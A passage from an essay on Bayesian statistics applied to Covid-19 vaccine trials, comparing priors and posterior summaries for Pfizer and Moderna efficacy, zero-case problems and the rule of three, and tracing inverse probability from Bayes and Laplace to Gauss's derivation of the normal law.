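| Flat in log rate ratio (Haldane) | Beta(8, 162) | 95.71% | 95.03% | 93.5% | 89.7% |

The medians for Pfizer range from 94.6% to 95.3%. A median converts correctly between scales, but it still depends on the choice of prior.

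Changing the prior can matter as much as changing the summary. For Pfizer, moving from the mode to the mean lowers VE by about 0.7 points in every row, and moving from the top row to the bottom raises it by about the same amount. The two changes nearly cancel, so the mode under a prior flat in VE and the mean under a prior flat in the log rate ratio are both about 95.0%. People debating whether to publish a mode or a mean therefore also need to say which prior they are using.

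Ji and Yuan's two-group model for the Pfizer trial has a posterior mean VE of 95.0%, the same as the figure Pfizer announced. In their 2021 preprint, they write the prior for each group's infection probability as f(p) ~ 1, a flat density, but call it improper, which a flat density between 0 and 1 is not. The posteriors they report are Beta(X, N − X), where X is the number of cases and N the number of people in the group. Those posteriors add nothing to the number of cases or non-cases, so they come from Haldane priors. Flat priors would give Beta(X + 1, N − X + 1) and lower the mean VE to 94.4%.

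The version Ji and Yuan published in January 2026 still has the formula f(p) ~ 1 beside the same posteriors. The slip doesn't affect their calculations, but a reader who took the formula literally would conclude that a flat prior gives a mean of 95.0%.

The 2026 version also compares priors. A copy of Pfizer's prior with a tenth of the weight, Beta(0.0700102, 0.1), gives a mean of 95.0%. In the two-group model, Beta(0.35, 0.65) for the vaccine group and Beta(0.5, 0.5) for the placebo group gives 94.8%, and Pfizer's own prior gives 94.6%. Ji and Yuan explain the lower means by the 30% efficacy built into these priors. This explanation holds if the baseline is the Haldane prior, because Pfizer's prior then acts like a tiny additional trial with 0.7 vaccinated cases and one control case, an efficacy of 30%. But if the baseline is a prior flat in VE, Pfizer's prior raises the mean from 94.4%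 to 94.6%.

### The argument over Pfizer's prior

Pfizer's protocol described Beta(0.700102, 1) as centred on a VE of 30%, "which may be considered pessimistic". Senn criticised this choice in 2021 and discussed the prior again in *The design and analysis of vaccine trials for COVID-19* (Senn, 2022), to which Gasparini replied. Both think the vaccine plainly worked and the prior hardly affected the answer. They disagree about how a company should choose a prior, which will matter more in a trial with fewer cases.

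Senn objects that a mean case share of 0.4118 does not centre the prior on a VE of 30%, because converting the mean case share to the VE scale does not give the mean VE. Gasparini concedes the point and would set the median instead.

The choice of 1 for the second parameter also looked arbitrary to Senn, because infinitely many pairs of parameters have the same mean. Beta(0.785, 1.12), for example, has the mean Pfizer wanted and the same variance as the uniform distribution. Senn suspects that Pfizer started from Beta(1, 1) and adjusted one parameter until the mean matched its target.

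Gasparini has a better explanation. A second parameter below 1 would make the density infinite at θ = 1, where every case comes from the vaccine group. The density is already infinite at θ = 0, so the prior would have two peaks, one for a perfect vaccine and one for a disastrous one. Among priors with the chosen mean that avoid this, a second parameter of exactly 1 gives the largest variance. This is a good reason for the choice, but it is a reconstruction of Pfizer's reasoning and doesn't rule out the simpler explanation.

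Senn and Gasparini disagree most sharply about the 30%. Pfizer wanted the vaccine to beat that boundary, and Senn sees no reason why a boundary should also serve as a prior belief. An analyst who wants the posterior probability that VE exceeds 30% can calculate it from any prior, including a conventional one such as Beta(1, 1) or Beta(1/2, 1/2). Gasparini answers that a company may reasonably use a pessimistic prior to persuade sceptics and to guard against accusations of biasing the analysis. Some statisticians recommend two priors for a trial, one for planning that expresses what the company believes and a more neutral one for the analysis.

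The principle is sound, but Beta(0.700102, 1) is a poor example of it. This prior gives a 19% probability that VE is above 90%, while D'Agostini and Esposito's flat prior, which is not considered pessimistic, gives 10%. Pfizer's prior does give a 38% probability that the vaccine is harmful, and it is certainly more pessimistic than the company's scientists must have been by mid-2020. Still, a sceptic would want a prior that is harder for the data to overcome. Beta(7, 10) has the same mean case share and ten times the weight, and it would have lowered Pfizer's posterior mean to 91.2%.

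The six significant figures in 0.700102 struck Senn as extraordinary. The arithmetic bears out Gasparini's guess that they come from rounding the case share too early:

0.4118/(1 − 0.4118) = 0.700102

Senn had already got the same number from the rounded mean, without remarking that the unrounded one gives 0.7.

The choice among these priors made little practical difference. Pfizer's posterior mean is 94.63% with the protocol's prior and 94.58% with either Gasparini's median-based version or Beta(0.785, 1.12). Gasparini and colleagues point out that the improper prior Beta(0, 0) requires no guess at the efficacy.

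### What flatness is good for

The best argument for a flat prior is that readers can replace it, as D'Agostini and Esposito do when they multiply a finished analysis by an expert's prior. This is very useful when the original model needed a long simulation.

Readers can multiply a published flat-prior posterior by their own prior only if they express that prior on the scale where the published one was flat. Suppose the published prior was flat in VE and an expert's prior is flat in the log rate ratio. Although both priors are flat, the expert's density for VE is proportional to 1/(1 − VE), and multiplying by it moves the low-dose group's peak from 90.0% to 93.5%. With Pfizer's published posterior, a reader would have to divide out the company's prior before applying another one. For a model this simple, publishing the case counts is easier for everyone.

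A second defence is that the data soon overwhelm any weak prior. We can estimate how soon. Replacing one of the five priors in the table with another is like adding or removing about one vaccinated case at most, which changes the rate ratio by roughly 1/y, where y is the number of control cases. The posterior standard deviation of the rate ratio is roughly √x/y for x vaccinated cases. The effect of the prior, as a fraction of the standard deviation, is therefore about

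1/√x

This is 0.35 with Pfizer's 8 vaccinated cases and 0.58 with the low-dose group's 3. A trial would need about 100 vaccinated cases to bring it down to 0.1. The formula doesn't include the 36,523 people in Pfizer's analysis or the 162 placebo cases. For a given number of control cases, the prior matters more for a better vaccine, because fewer vaccinated people fall ill.

### Flat priors and exaggerated effects

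Critics complain that flat priors treat enormous effects as plausible, which is a more serious problem than sensitivity to the scale. This is clearest for an effect that can take any value, such as a log rate ratio. If the estimate b has a normally distributed error with standard error s, a flat prior on the true effect gives a normal posterior centred on b. The posterior mode, median and mean all equal b, so choosing between them cannot correct an estimate that is too large.

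Estimates that attract attention tend to be too large. Van Zwet, Schwab and Senn (2020) measured by how much in *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage*. They collected the main result of each of 23,747 randomised trials from the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews and divided each estimate by its standard error to get a z-value. The z-values vary partly because treatments differ in their effects and partly by chance. Chance contributes a variance of 1, so removing it leaves the distribution of the true effects, measured in standard errors.

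Half of the true effects were smaller than 0.84 standard errors. A trial with an effect of that size has only a 13% chance of reaching statistical significance at the usual 5% level (its power). If it does reach significance, random error has inflated the estimate, which is on average 2.9 times as large as the true effect. When we don't know the trial's power, an estimate that is only just significant is typically 1.7 times as large as the true effect.

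van Zwet and colleagues propose using the distribution of effects in the database as a prior, and reporting the resulting posterior mean. This pulls every estimate towards zero, so statisticians call it shrinkage. An estimate that is only just significant shrinks to about 63% of its original size, while one that is many standard errors from zero hardly moves.

Treatments that reach a large final trial do better than average, as expected. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (2020) applies a similar method to 178 placebo-controlled phase 3 trials from the same database. A just-significant estimate from such a trial needs to be divided by only 1.15, and the probability that the true effect is in the opposite direction is about 3%.

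The following table applies both distributions to the log rate ratios of the Covid-19 trials and converts the results back to VE.

| Trial | Observed VE | Shrunk, all Cochrane trials | Shrunk, phase 3 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| AstraZeneca, low dose then standard dose | 90% | 84% | 87% |
| AstraZeneca, two standard doses | 62% | 55% | 58% |

Pfizer's result is more than eight standard errors from zero, so shrinkage lowers it by only about a point. It lowers the low-dose result by three to six points. These figures are rough, particularly for the low-dose group, because the method assumes normally distributed errors and three cases are too few for that.

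A fair objection to the whole approach is that a vaccine with strong antibody responses in early trials is not a random draw from a database of medical treatments. Van Zwet and colleagues expect both frequentists and Bayesians to resist on this point, and offer the method as an addition to other analyses. But a flat prior on the log rate ratio is also an assumption about which effects are plausible, and it is much harder to believe, because it gives efficacies between 99% and 99.9% as much weight as those between 0 and 90%.

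A prior that is flat in VE is much less vulnerable to this criticism, because VE can't exceed 100%. On the log scale, its density falls as the effect grows. It gives posterior means of 94.4% for Pfizer and 85.7% for the low-dose group, which are close to the shrunken estimates. This supports D'Agostini and Esposito's choice of prior, though they don't make the argument themselves. Their mean is lower than the observed efficacy because their prior already shrinks the estimate somewhat.

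### The FDA's advice and the industry's reply

The FDA's January 2026 draft guidance separates noninformative priors, which use no outside information, from minimally informative ones, which reflect general knowledge such as the plausible size of an effect. It does not recommend a single way to construct a noninformative prior. The FDA expects the data to overwhelm both types in many trials, but warns that they may put weight on values "we know to be unlikely". It also warns that a prior that looks neutral for one quantity may induce an unintended prior on a transformed version of it, and asks companies to examine these induced priors while designing the trial.

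*Confidence interval estimation for vaccine efficacy against COVID-19* describes Pfizer's prior as minimally informative, which is fair for the case share. But on the VE scale, the prior implies a median efficacy of 41% and a more than one in three chance that the vaccine does harm. Neither figure is apparent from the description "centred on 30%".

The FDA also discusses sceptical priors, which express doubt about very large effects. It suggests them for a drug when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed, or when the drug is unlikely to be more than a small improvement on existing treatments. They can also help in trials that may stop early, because stronger evidence is then needed before good early results, which may be due to chance, count as success. The FDA acknowledges that sceptical priors have not been standard practice in drug development.

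PhRMA, the main American drug industry group, told the FDA that the agency's demands for justification could discourage the use of noninformative priors (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Industry asks FDA to affirm Bayesian methods guidance applies broadly to drugs*). PhRMA argued that such priors contain few assumptions, so "there is less information to justify and check". It asked the FDA to set separate expectations for noninformative, minimally informative and informative priors, and to count sceptical priors as informative.

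A company that borrows results from earlier trials has far more to defend than one that doesn't, so separate expectations seem sensible. But the scale on which a prior is flat is also an assumption, and in a small trial it needs checking. Pfizer's Brazilian subgroup had one case in the vaccine group and eight in the placebo group. With equal follow-up, the posterior mean VE is 70% if the prior is flat in VE, 75% if it is flat in the case share, and 86% if it is flat in the log rate ratio. With the last prior, the density for VE peaks at 100%, even though there was a case in the vaccine group.

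## When the vaccine group has no cases

On 30 November 2020, Moderna announced that "vaccine efficacy against severe COVID-19 was 100%". Thirty of the 185 people who fell ill in its placebo group had severe disease, compared with none of the 11 in the vaccine group. A news report on the Pulitzer Center's website called this "more impressive still" than the 94.1% efficacy against Covid-19 of any severity.

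The 100% figure is correct as an observed efficacy, because 1 − 0/30 is 100%. But 1 − 0/1 is also 100%, so the figure alone doesn't show how much evidence there is.

### A peak at the edge

With no cases in the vaccine group and y in the placebo group, the binomial likelihood reduces to

(1 − θ)ʸ = (2 − VE)⁻ʸ

When the vaccine group has no cases, the likelihood increases with vaccine efficacy (VE) up to 100%. Under a flat prior, the posterior therefore peaks at 100%, however few placebo cases there were. The number of placebo cases affects only how steep the curve is. At a VE of 90%, the likelihood is 6% of its peak value with 30 placebo cases and 91% with one.

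The FDA's *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine Emergency Use Authorization Review Memorandum* includes interim results for all Covid-19 that show 100% efficacy for Asian participants (0 cases in the vaccine group, 3 in the placebo group) and multiracial participants (0 and 1). The FDA warned that such small numbers limit the conclusions we can draw. It gave no confidence intervals for these groups because Moderna's regression couldn't produce a lower limit. The regression estimates the logarithm of the rate ratio, which goes to minus infinity when the vaccine group has no cases.

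Other methods still give an interval. Moderna's *Clinical Study Report mRNA-1273-P301*, completed in August 2021, includes an "exact method" for severe disease, based on how the cases split between the groups. With equal follow-up this is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which for 0 cases against 30 gives an efficacy of 86.9% to 100%.

### The mean, the median and a lower limit

With a prior flat in the case share, the posterior is Beta(1, 31). The probability that θ is above some value t is then (1 − t)³¹, which gives a simple formula for efficacy:

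P(VE > v) = 1 − (2 − v)⁻³¹

Setting this to 0.95 gives v = 89.9%, so there is a 95% probability that VE is above 89.9%. The median is 97.7%. The mean rate ratio is 1/30, so the mean VE is 96.7%.

The next table repeats the calculation for other numbers of placebo cases. The value 11 is the number of severe cases in Moderna's first announcement, according to CIDRAP's *Early data show Moderna's COVID vaccine 94.5% effective*.

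| Cases (vaccine : placebo) | Mode | Median | Mean | 95% probability that VE is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 : 1 | 100% | 58.6% | 0% | −247% |
| 0 : 3 | 100% | 81.1% | 66.7% | −11% |
| 0 : 11 | 100% | 94.1% | 90.9% | 71.6% |
| 0 : 18 | 100% | 96.3% | 94.4% | 82.9% |
| 0 : 30 | 100% | 97.7% | 96.7% | 89.9% |

The mean in the top row is 0% because this prior allows for harmful vaccines, and a single case does little to rule them out.

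An equal-tailed interval is a poor choice here. For 0 cases against 30, it runs from 87.4% to 99.9% and leaves out the values closest to 100%, where the posterior peaks. The highest-density interval, from 89.9% to 100%, makes more sense because nothing in the data justifies excluding those values.

The row with 18 placebo cases matches a Pfizer trial in 12- to 15-year-olds, which the company also announced as showing 100% efficacy. None of the 1,131 vaccinated adolescents fell ill, compared with 18 of the 1,129 given a placebo. Allen Downey analysed the trial in *Estimating vaccine efficacy*, a supplement to the textbook *Think Bayes*, using a flat prior on each group's risk of infection. His posterior for VE has a mean of about 94% and a 95% credible interval from 79% to 99.9%. He concludes that the vaccine works about as well in adolescents as in adults. The absence of cases in the vaccine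 group is only weak evidence that it works better in adolescents, because if VE were 95%, as in the adult trial, 42% of trials with 18 cases would have none in that group.

### The rule of three

We can quickly estimate a lower limit for VE without a computer. If we expect m cases in a group, the probability of seeing none is exp(−m), which falls to 5% when m is almost exactly 3. Zero cases are therefore compatible with an expected number of up to about three. Comparing this with 30 placebo cases gives a VE of at least 1 − 3/30, or 90%. Allowing for chance in the placebo count as well lowers the limit slightly, to 89.5%.

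The usual version of this rule of three concerns a single risk. If none of n people has an event, the frequentist 95% upper limit for its probability is about 3/n. A flat prior gives nearly the same limit. With a flat prior on the expected count m, the posterior density after a zero count is exp(−m), so there is a 95% probability that m is below 3. The posterior mean of m is 1, so the flat-prior mean VE for Moderna is close to the estimate that a single vaccinated case would have given.

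### What the 92% measures

D'Agostini and Esposito objected to Moderna's 100% and wrote that "a more sound 92% should be quoted". They got this figure by applying the rule of succession to the 11 vaccinated people who fell ill, none of them severely:

(11 + 1) / (11 + 2) = 12/13 = 92.3%

The 92% is the probability that a vaccinated person who falls ill avoids severe disease. Efficacy against severe disease compares the rates of severe disease in the vaccine and placebo groups, so it also takes into account the people the vaccine kept from falling ill at all. The 92% can't replace an efficacy because it doesn't use the placebo group.

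We can see the problem by doing the same calculation for the placebo group, where 155 of the 185 cases were not severe. The rule of succession gives the placebo a score of 156/187, or 83%. The measure also gives a vaccine a lower score for preventing mild disease. If Moderna's vaccine group had had 100 mild cases instead of 11, the score would have risen to 101/102, or 99%, and if it had had no cases, the score would have fallen to 50%.

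D'Agostini and Esposito's model contains everything needed for the right quantity. The rate ratio for severe disease is the rate ratio for all cases times the ratio of the two groups' risks of severe disease once ill. Under their flat priors, these parts are independent in the posterior, so we can multiply their means:

(12/184) × (1/13) × (186/30) = 3.1%

The first factor is the mean rate ratio for all cases, the second is the mean risk of severe disease in vaccinated cases, and the third is the mean of the reciprocal of that risk in placebo cases. The result is a VE of 96.9% against severe disease, almost the same as the 96.7% from the severe cases alone.

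They are still right to complain about the missing uncertainty. They estimate the risk of severe disease as 7.7% in Moderna's vaccinated cases, with a standard deviation of 7.1 points, and 17.0% in its placebo cases, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. These distributions overlap a lot. If vaccinated cases had the same risk as placebo cases, a group of 11 would include no severe cases about 14% of the time. The announcement therefore gave little evidence that the vaccine made illness milder, as opposed to less common.

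D'Agostini and Esposito also point out that one severe case in the vaccine group would have been unsurprising. The FDA's *Moderna COVID-19 Vaccine Frequently Asked Questions* mentions a severe case in that group that was found after the analysis and not yet confirmed. Including it would lower the observed efficacy to 96.7% and the flat-prior mean to 93.3%. *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials* calculates an efficacy of 88.9% for Pfizer, which had one severe case in its vaccine group and nine in its placebo group, and compares it with Moderna's 100%. Pfizer's figure would also have been 100% if the one case in its vaccine group had not been severe.

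### Which prior for a zero?

Zero counts make the choice of prior unusually important. For a Beta(a, b) prior and 0 cases against 30, the mean rate ratio is

a / (b + 29)

The estimate is proportional to a, which the analyst chose before seeing any data. Halving a halves the expected number of severe cases among vaccinated people.

| Prior | Posterior for θ | Median VE | Mean VE | 95% probability that VE is above |
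|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat in VE | Beta(1, 29) | 97.6% | 96.4% | 89.1% |
| Flat in case share | Beta(1, 31) | 97.7% | 96.7% | 89.9% |
| Jeffreys | Beta(0.5, 30.5) | 99.2% | 98.3% | 93.4% |
| Haldane | Beta(0, 30) | none | none | none |

With no vaccinated cases, the posterior from Haldane's prior cannot be rescaled into a probability distribution, because the prior's total weight near a VE of 100% is infinite and the likelihood does nothing to offset it. Priors close to Haldane's give a valid posterior, but not a useful one. Ji and Yuan's copy of Pfizer's prior with a tenth of the weight would give a posterior mean of 99.8%, compared with 97.7% for Pfizer's own prior. With Pfizer's 8 vaccinated cases, the means from these two priors differed by only 0.4 percentage points.

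Statisticians mainly disagree about whether to use the uniform prior or the Jeffreys prior. *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2008) compares the two for zero events, and *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) supports the uniform prior among the noninformative candidates. *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (Tuyl, 2017) extends the defence to outcomes with more than two categories. Tuyl argues that a rival "overall objective" prior is inadequate when some categories are empty, and that the uniform prior, which Jeffreys himself had proposed for this problem, needs no replacement.

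Critics of the Jeffreys prior worry that its density is infinite at a VE of 100%, where a zero count puts the peak of the likelihood. After Moderna's 0 cases against 30, the probability that VE is above 99% is 56% with the Jeffreys prior and 27% with the uniform one. But Jeffreys intervals have better worst-case coverage than uniform-prior ones, and neither argument settles which prior to use. The lower limit for VE is less sensitive to this choice than the mean. Switching from the uniform prior to the Jeffreys prior halves the mean rate ratio but reduces its upper limit, which gives the lower limit for VE, by only a third.

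Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend instead putting real information into the prior, because noninformative priors give conflicting results when there are no events. They also warn that cautious choices can lead to worse decisions later. Suppose a health service, to be safe, treats Moderna's efficacy against severe disease as 89.9%, the lower limit. It would then prefer a rival vaccine with a well-established efficacy of 92%. For every 100 severe cases without vaccination, 8 would still occur with the rival, compared with an expected 3.3 with Moderna's vaccine.

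An obvious source of information is the vaccine's performance against milder disease, with 11 cases in the vaccine group and 155 in the placebo group. If we assume that the vaccine works equally well against severe disease, these cases count in full and the mean is 93.5%. If we give them a tenth of their weight, the mean is 95.4%. Experts on the disease should choose the weight, but they may find it hard to state. Longford (2009), in *Analysis of all-zero binomial outcomes with borderline and equilibrium priors*, simplifies their task by asking them only whether certain borderline priors are plausible.

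*Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies* (Semkow, 2023) finds no acceptable solution in classical statistics for detectors that register no events. For vaccines this conclusion seems too strong, because the rule of three and the Clopper–Pearson method both give usable limits. It is fairer as a criticism of the classical point estimate.

All the priors in the table give zero probability to an efficacy of exactly 100%. Someone who thinks complete protection is possible has to add a lump of probability there. If the lump starts at 10%, with the rest spread uniformly over the case share, Moderna's 30 severe cases raise it to more than three quarters. A single confirmed severe case in the vaccine group would then reduce it to zero.

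### The later counts

The blinded part of Moderna's trial continued until 26 March 2021. El Sahly, Baden and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of the mRNA-1273 SARS-CoV-2 Vaccine at Completion of Blinded Phase*, reported 2 severe cases in the vaccine group and 106 in the placebo group, for an efficacy of 98.2% (95% confidence interval 92.8% to 99.6%). These counts include only cases that an independent committee accepted. In Moderna's study report, the counts without that review are 3 and 118, for an efficacy of 97.6%.

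The early summaries can be tested as forecasts. If the first 30 severe cases are all among the placebo group's 106, that group had 76 more. Over the same period, the uniform-prior mean would have predicted 2.5 severe cases in the vaccine group, the Jeffreys mean 1.3, and an efficacy of exactly 100% none. The vaccine group had 2, which rules out the 100% forecast but can't separate the other two. With the full counts, the means are 97.2% for the uniform prior and 97.6% for the Jeffreys prior, so they now differ by less than half a point, down from 1.6 points.

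Later data provide a counterpart to D'Agostini and Esposito's 92%. Of the 55 vaccinated people who fell ill, 53 (96%) avoided severe disease, compared with 86% of the 744 who fell ill in the placebo group. If the risk of severe disease were the same in both groups, two or fewer severe cases among 55 would occur only about 1% of the time. By then there was good evidence that vaccinated people who fell ill were less likely to become severely ill.

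The final results can also be used to check the interim estimates for subgroups that had no vaccinated cases at the time. These figures are for all Covid-19, and the means use the uniform prior on the case share.

| Subgroup | Interim cases | Posterior mean | Final cases | Final VE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 and older | 0 : 15 | 93.3% | 9 : 100 | 91.5% |
| 75 and older | 0 : 3 | 66.7% | 0 : 19 | 100% |
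| Hispanic or Latino | 0 : 12 | 91.7% | 10 : 177 | 94.8% |
| Black | 0 : 4 | 75.0% | 4 : 41 | 91.1% |
| Asian | 0 : 3 | 66.7% | 1 : 29 | 96.6% |

The interim estimate of 100% was above the final estimate in four of the five groups, but the posterior mean was much too low in groups with three or four cases. The trial's overall interim efficacy of 94.5% was the best guide, falling within six percentage points of the final figure in all five groups. This supports Winkler and colleagues' case for informative priors, although the five groups overlap and the final counts include the interim ones.

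The same paper still reports an efficacy of 100% against death from Covid-19, based on 0 deaths in the vaccine group and 3 in the comparison group, and lists the lower limit as impossible to estimate. That analysis included only people who had received both doses, so it left out a participant who died of Covid-19 after receiving one dose of the vaccine.

None of this shows how well the vaccine works under very different conditions. El Sahly and colleagues note that few variants of concern were circulating during the blinded phase, and that the trial excluded children, pregnant women and people with weakened immune systems. After the vaccine was authorised in December 2020, placebo recipients could ask for it, so the comparison group gradually disappeared.

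Baden, El Sahly and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults*, followed the participants through the later waves. From September to November 2021, when the Delta variant dominated, they recorded 42 severe cases among vaccinated people who had not yet had a booster. The rate in the original vaccine group was 1.26 per thousand person-months, compared with about 1.6 in the placebo group during the blinded phase. These rates come from different periods, with different variants and chances of exposure, so the 21% difference between them doesn't measure the vaccine's efficacy. "Severe" was also a broad category that included anyone with a low enough blood-oxygen reading. Of the 167 severe cases after boosters, only one led to a hospital stay for Covid-19.

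## Bayes, Laplace and Gauss on estimates from a uniform prior

Bayes, Laplace and Gauss calculated posteriors from uniform priors but summarised them differently. Bayes wanted the probability that an unknown quantity lies in a given range. Laplace used the posterior mean to predict events and the posterior median to combine measurements, while Gauss at first chose the mode. Their approach became known as inverse probability because it involves reasoning from observed effects back to their causes.

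### Bayes's table

In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances*, Bayes used the number of times an event had happened and failed to find the chance that its probability lies between two given values. Richard Price found the essay among Bayes's papers after Bayes died and sent it to the Royal Society, where it was read in December 1763. Abraham de Moivre had already worked in the opposite direction, from a known probability to the likely number of successes.

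Bayes imagined a level square table on which a ball is equally likely to stop anywhere. Someone throws a ball and draws a line parallel to one edge of the table through the place where it stops. They then throw another ball n times and count a success whenever it stops on a chosen side of the line. If that side covers a fraction θ of the table, each throw has a probability θ of success. We know only that x of the n throws were successes, and have to infer θ.

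On this table the uniform prior is a physical fact, because the first ball is equally likely to put the line at any distance across. Bayes proved that the probability of θ lying between two limits a and b is the area under the curve θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ between them, divided by the whole area:

P(a < θ < b) = ∫ θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ dθ (from a to b) / ∫ θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ dθ (from 0 to 1)

The same formula gives the probability of any credible interval, such as the one for Pfizer's case share. The exact calculation is impractical for large counts, so Bayes gave an approximate rule for ranges centred on the observed proportion x/n. This proportion is the posterior mode, but he didn't recommend it, or any other single value, as an estimate.

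### The argument of the scholium

Most unknown probabilities don't come from a table like this. According to Price, Bayes at first assumed that an unknown probability is equally likely to lie in any two ranges of the same width. He then worried that not everyone would find this reasonable, so he kept the assumption out of his proofs and defended it in a scholium, an explanatory note.

The defence starts from the number of successes. Before anyone throws the first ball, the probability of x successes in n throws is

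∫ C(n, x) · θˣ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ˣ dθ = 1/(n + 1)

where the integral runs from 0 to 1. The answer doesn't depend on x, so every number of successes from 0 to n is equally likely. If we know nothing about an event, Bayes argued, we also have no reason to expect one number of successes rather than another. We should therefore reason about it as we would about the table.

Assuming that every number of successes is equally likely is better than assuming a flat prior directly, because a count of successes is the same whatever scale we use for the unknown probability θ. But the assumption has to hold for every number of trials n. With a single trial, any prior with a mean of 1/2, including the Jeffreys prior, makes success and failure equally likely. If the assumption holds for every n, the probability of n successes in n trials is 1/(n + 1). This probability is the average of θⁿ under the prior, and only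 the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 has these averages for every n. Bayes did not prove this last step.

It is also debatable whether ignorance makes all counts equally likely. In a vaccine trial with 170 cases, Bayes's rule would make 170 vaccinated cases and no control cases as probable beforehand as an even split. D'Agostini and Esposito's prior, which is flat in VE, doesn't satisfy his condition. It gives the first case only a 31% probability of being vaccinated, because it assumes the vaccine does no harm.

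### Laplace's predictions

Laplace developed inverse probability in a memoir of 1774, apparently without knowing Bayes's essay. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) describes the memoir as the first widely read presentation of the subject. In *Bayes*, a chapter of his 1865 history of probability, Todhunter credits Bayes with starting the investigation and Laplace with stating the general principle.

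If several causes are equally probable beforehand, the probability of each one after an event is proportional to the probability of the event given that cause. Laplace applied this principle to births in *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781). He treated all values of the probability of a boy from zero to one as equally probable because he knew nothing about it beforehand. To predict future births, he averaged over the posterior. For a single birth, the predicted probability of a boy is the posterior mean, which is given by the rule of succession.

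Laplace also calculated the probability that an unknown proportion lies on one side of a threshold. Paris recorded the births of 251,527 boys and 241,945 girls between 1745 and 1770. Under a uniform prior, the probability that a birth is no more likely to be a boy than a girl is about 10⁻⁴².

Laplace showed that, with many observations, we can use a shortcut to predict a future event by setting the unknown probability to the posterior mode, as long as the event is simple compared with the data. But if we use this shortcut to calculate the probability that the whole set of observations will repeat exactly, the result is too high by a factor of about √2.

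We can check this with Pfizer's counts and a flat prior on the case share. Suppose a second trial also has 170 cases. If we set the case share to its mode, the probability of the same split of 8 and 162 is 14.3%. If we average over the posterior, it is 10.1%, lower by a factor of 1.42. Using the mode makes the forecast too confident because it leaves out the uncertainty about the case share.

### Causes that are not equally probable

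Laplace did not always assume a uniform prior. In the 1781 memoir he considered two players of unknown skill. A given player has a 1/4 chance of winning the first two games if the players are equally good, and a higher chance if one is better but we don't know which. Laplace calculated this higher chance by multiplying the probability of two wins at each possible difference in skill by the probability of that difference, then adding up the results. The answer is 1/3 when all possible differences are equally probable.

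But Laplace thought it more natural to derive these probabilities from the skills of all players. He imagined a curve whose height at each skill level is proportional to the number of players at that level. Van Zwet and colleagues used the same idea when they took a prior for treatment effects from a database of trials. Laplace acknowledged that without such a curve we are "reduced to choosing the most likely functions". He later gave the general rule for causes that are not equally probable, which is to multiply the prior by the likelihood.

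### The median for measurements

Laplace considered several observers who time the same astronomical event and get different answers. For each possible true time, he multiplied the probabilities of the errors the observers would have made. He called the result the curve of probabilities, and it is the posterior under a uniform prior.

Laplace pointed out that we can define the middle of such a curve in infinitely many ways. He discussed its peak, its centre of gravity (the mean) and the value that divides its area in half (the median). He chose the value with the smallest expected absolute error, which he had proved in 1774 to be the median. He justified this by analogy with games of chance, where we value a bet by multiplying each gain by its probability and adding the products. The analogy explains why he averaged the errors, but not why an error of two seconds should count exactly twice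 as much as an error of one.

The choice of estimate matters when there are few observations. Suppose three observers record times of 0, 1 and 5 seconds after a reference point, and the density of an error e is proportional to exp(−|e|), a type of error law that Laplace tried in 1774. The posterior mode is then 1.00 seconds, the median 1.12 and the mean 1.29. All three are well below the ordinary average of the recorded times, 2.00 seconds.

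Laplace needed to know the error law to find the median, but he usually didn't know it. In 1781 he proposed a different law, with a density proportional to log(a/|e|) for errors up to a limit a. He admitted the calculations were very difficult and recommended them only for delicate work such as observations of the transit of Venus. His method gave the arithmetic mean if errors of any size were possible and nearly equally likely, but he considered those assumptions "beyond all likelihood".

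### Most probable values without a prior

Other mathematicians had looked for the value that makes the observations most probable, without using a prior. Johann Heinrich Lambert did this in 1760 with a roughly symmetrical, single-peaked error curve that he only drew. Joseph-Louis Lagrange showed that the probability of a set of observations is greatest when the probability of each possible value equals its observed frequency. With two categories, this gives x/N, the maximum likelihood estimate of the case share.

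Daniel Bernoulli used a semicircle as his error curve in 1778. If r is the largest possible error, the density of an error e is proportional to √(r² − e²). Multiplying the densities and setting the slope of the logarithm to zero gives

e₁/(r² − e₁²) + e₂/(r² − e₂²) + … = 0

Each error is divided by a number that gets smaller as the error grows, so outlying observations pull the estimate more than they pull an ordinary average. If r is 1 and the observations are 0, 0.2 and 1, the estimate is 0.44 and the average is 0.40.

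These were maximum likelihood estimates, though not yet called that. In *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood*, Stigler (2007) finds no reasoned defence of them at the time. Their inventors called a value most probable because it maximised the probability of the data, "the only probability in sight".

### Gauss's derivation of the normal law

Gauss explicitly used a uniform prior in *Theoria motus corporum coelestium in sectionibus conicis solem ambientium* (1809), a book on the orbits of planets and comets. He chose the posterior mode as his estimate and derived the error law by asking which law would make the mode equal the arithmetic mean.

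Let x₁, …, xₙ be the observations, μ the true value and φ(e) the density of an error e. Gauss assumed that φ is the same for every observation, symmetrical about zero and highest there. Under the uniform prior, the posterior for μ is proportional to

φ(x₁ − μ) · φ(x₂ − μ) · … · φ(xₙ − μ)

Write g(e) for the slope of log φ(e). At the posterior's peak, the slope of its logarithm is zero, so

g(x₁ − μ) + g(x₂ − μ) + … + g(xₙ − μ) = 0

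Gauss required the arithmetic mean to solve this equation for every possible set of observations, which allowed him to pick a convenient one. Let one observation lie (n − 1)a above the mean and the other n − 1 observations each lie a below it. The equation becomes

g((n − 1)a) + (n − 1) · g(−a) = 0

Because φ is symmetrical, g(−a) = −g(a), and therefore

g((n − 1)a) = (n − 1) · g(a)

Multiplying an error by a whole number thus multiplies g by the same number. If g is continuous, it must be proportional to the error. We can write it as g(e) = −2h²e, with a minus sign because φ falls on either side of zero. Integrating gives log φ(e) = −h²e² + constant, and so

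φ(e) = (h/√π) · exp(−h²e²)

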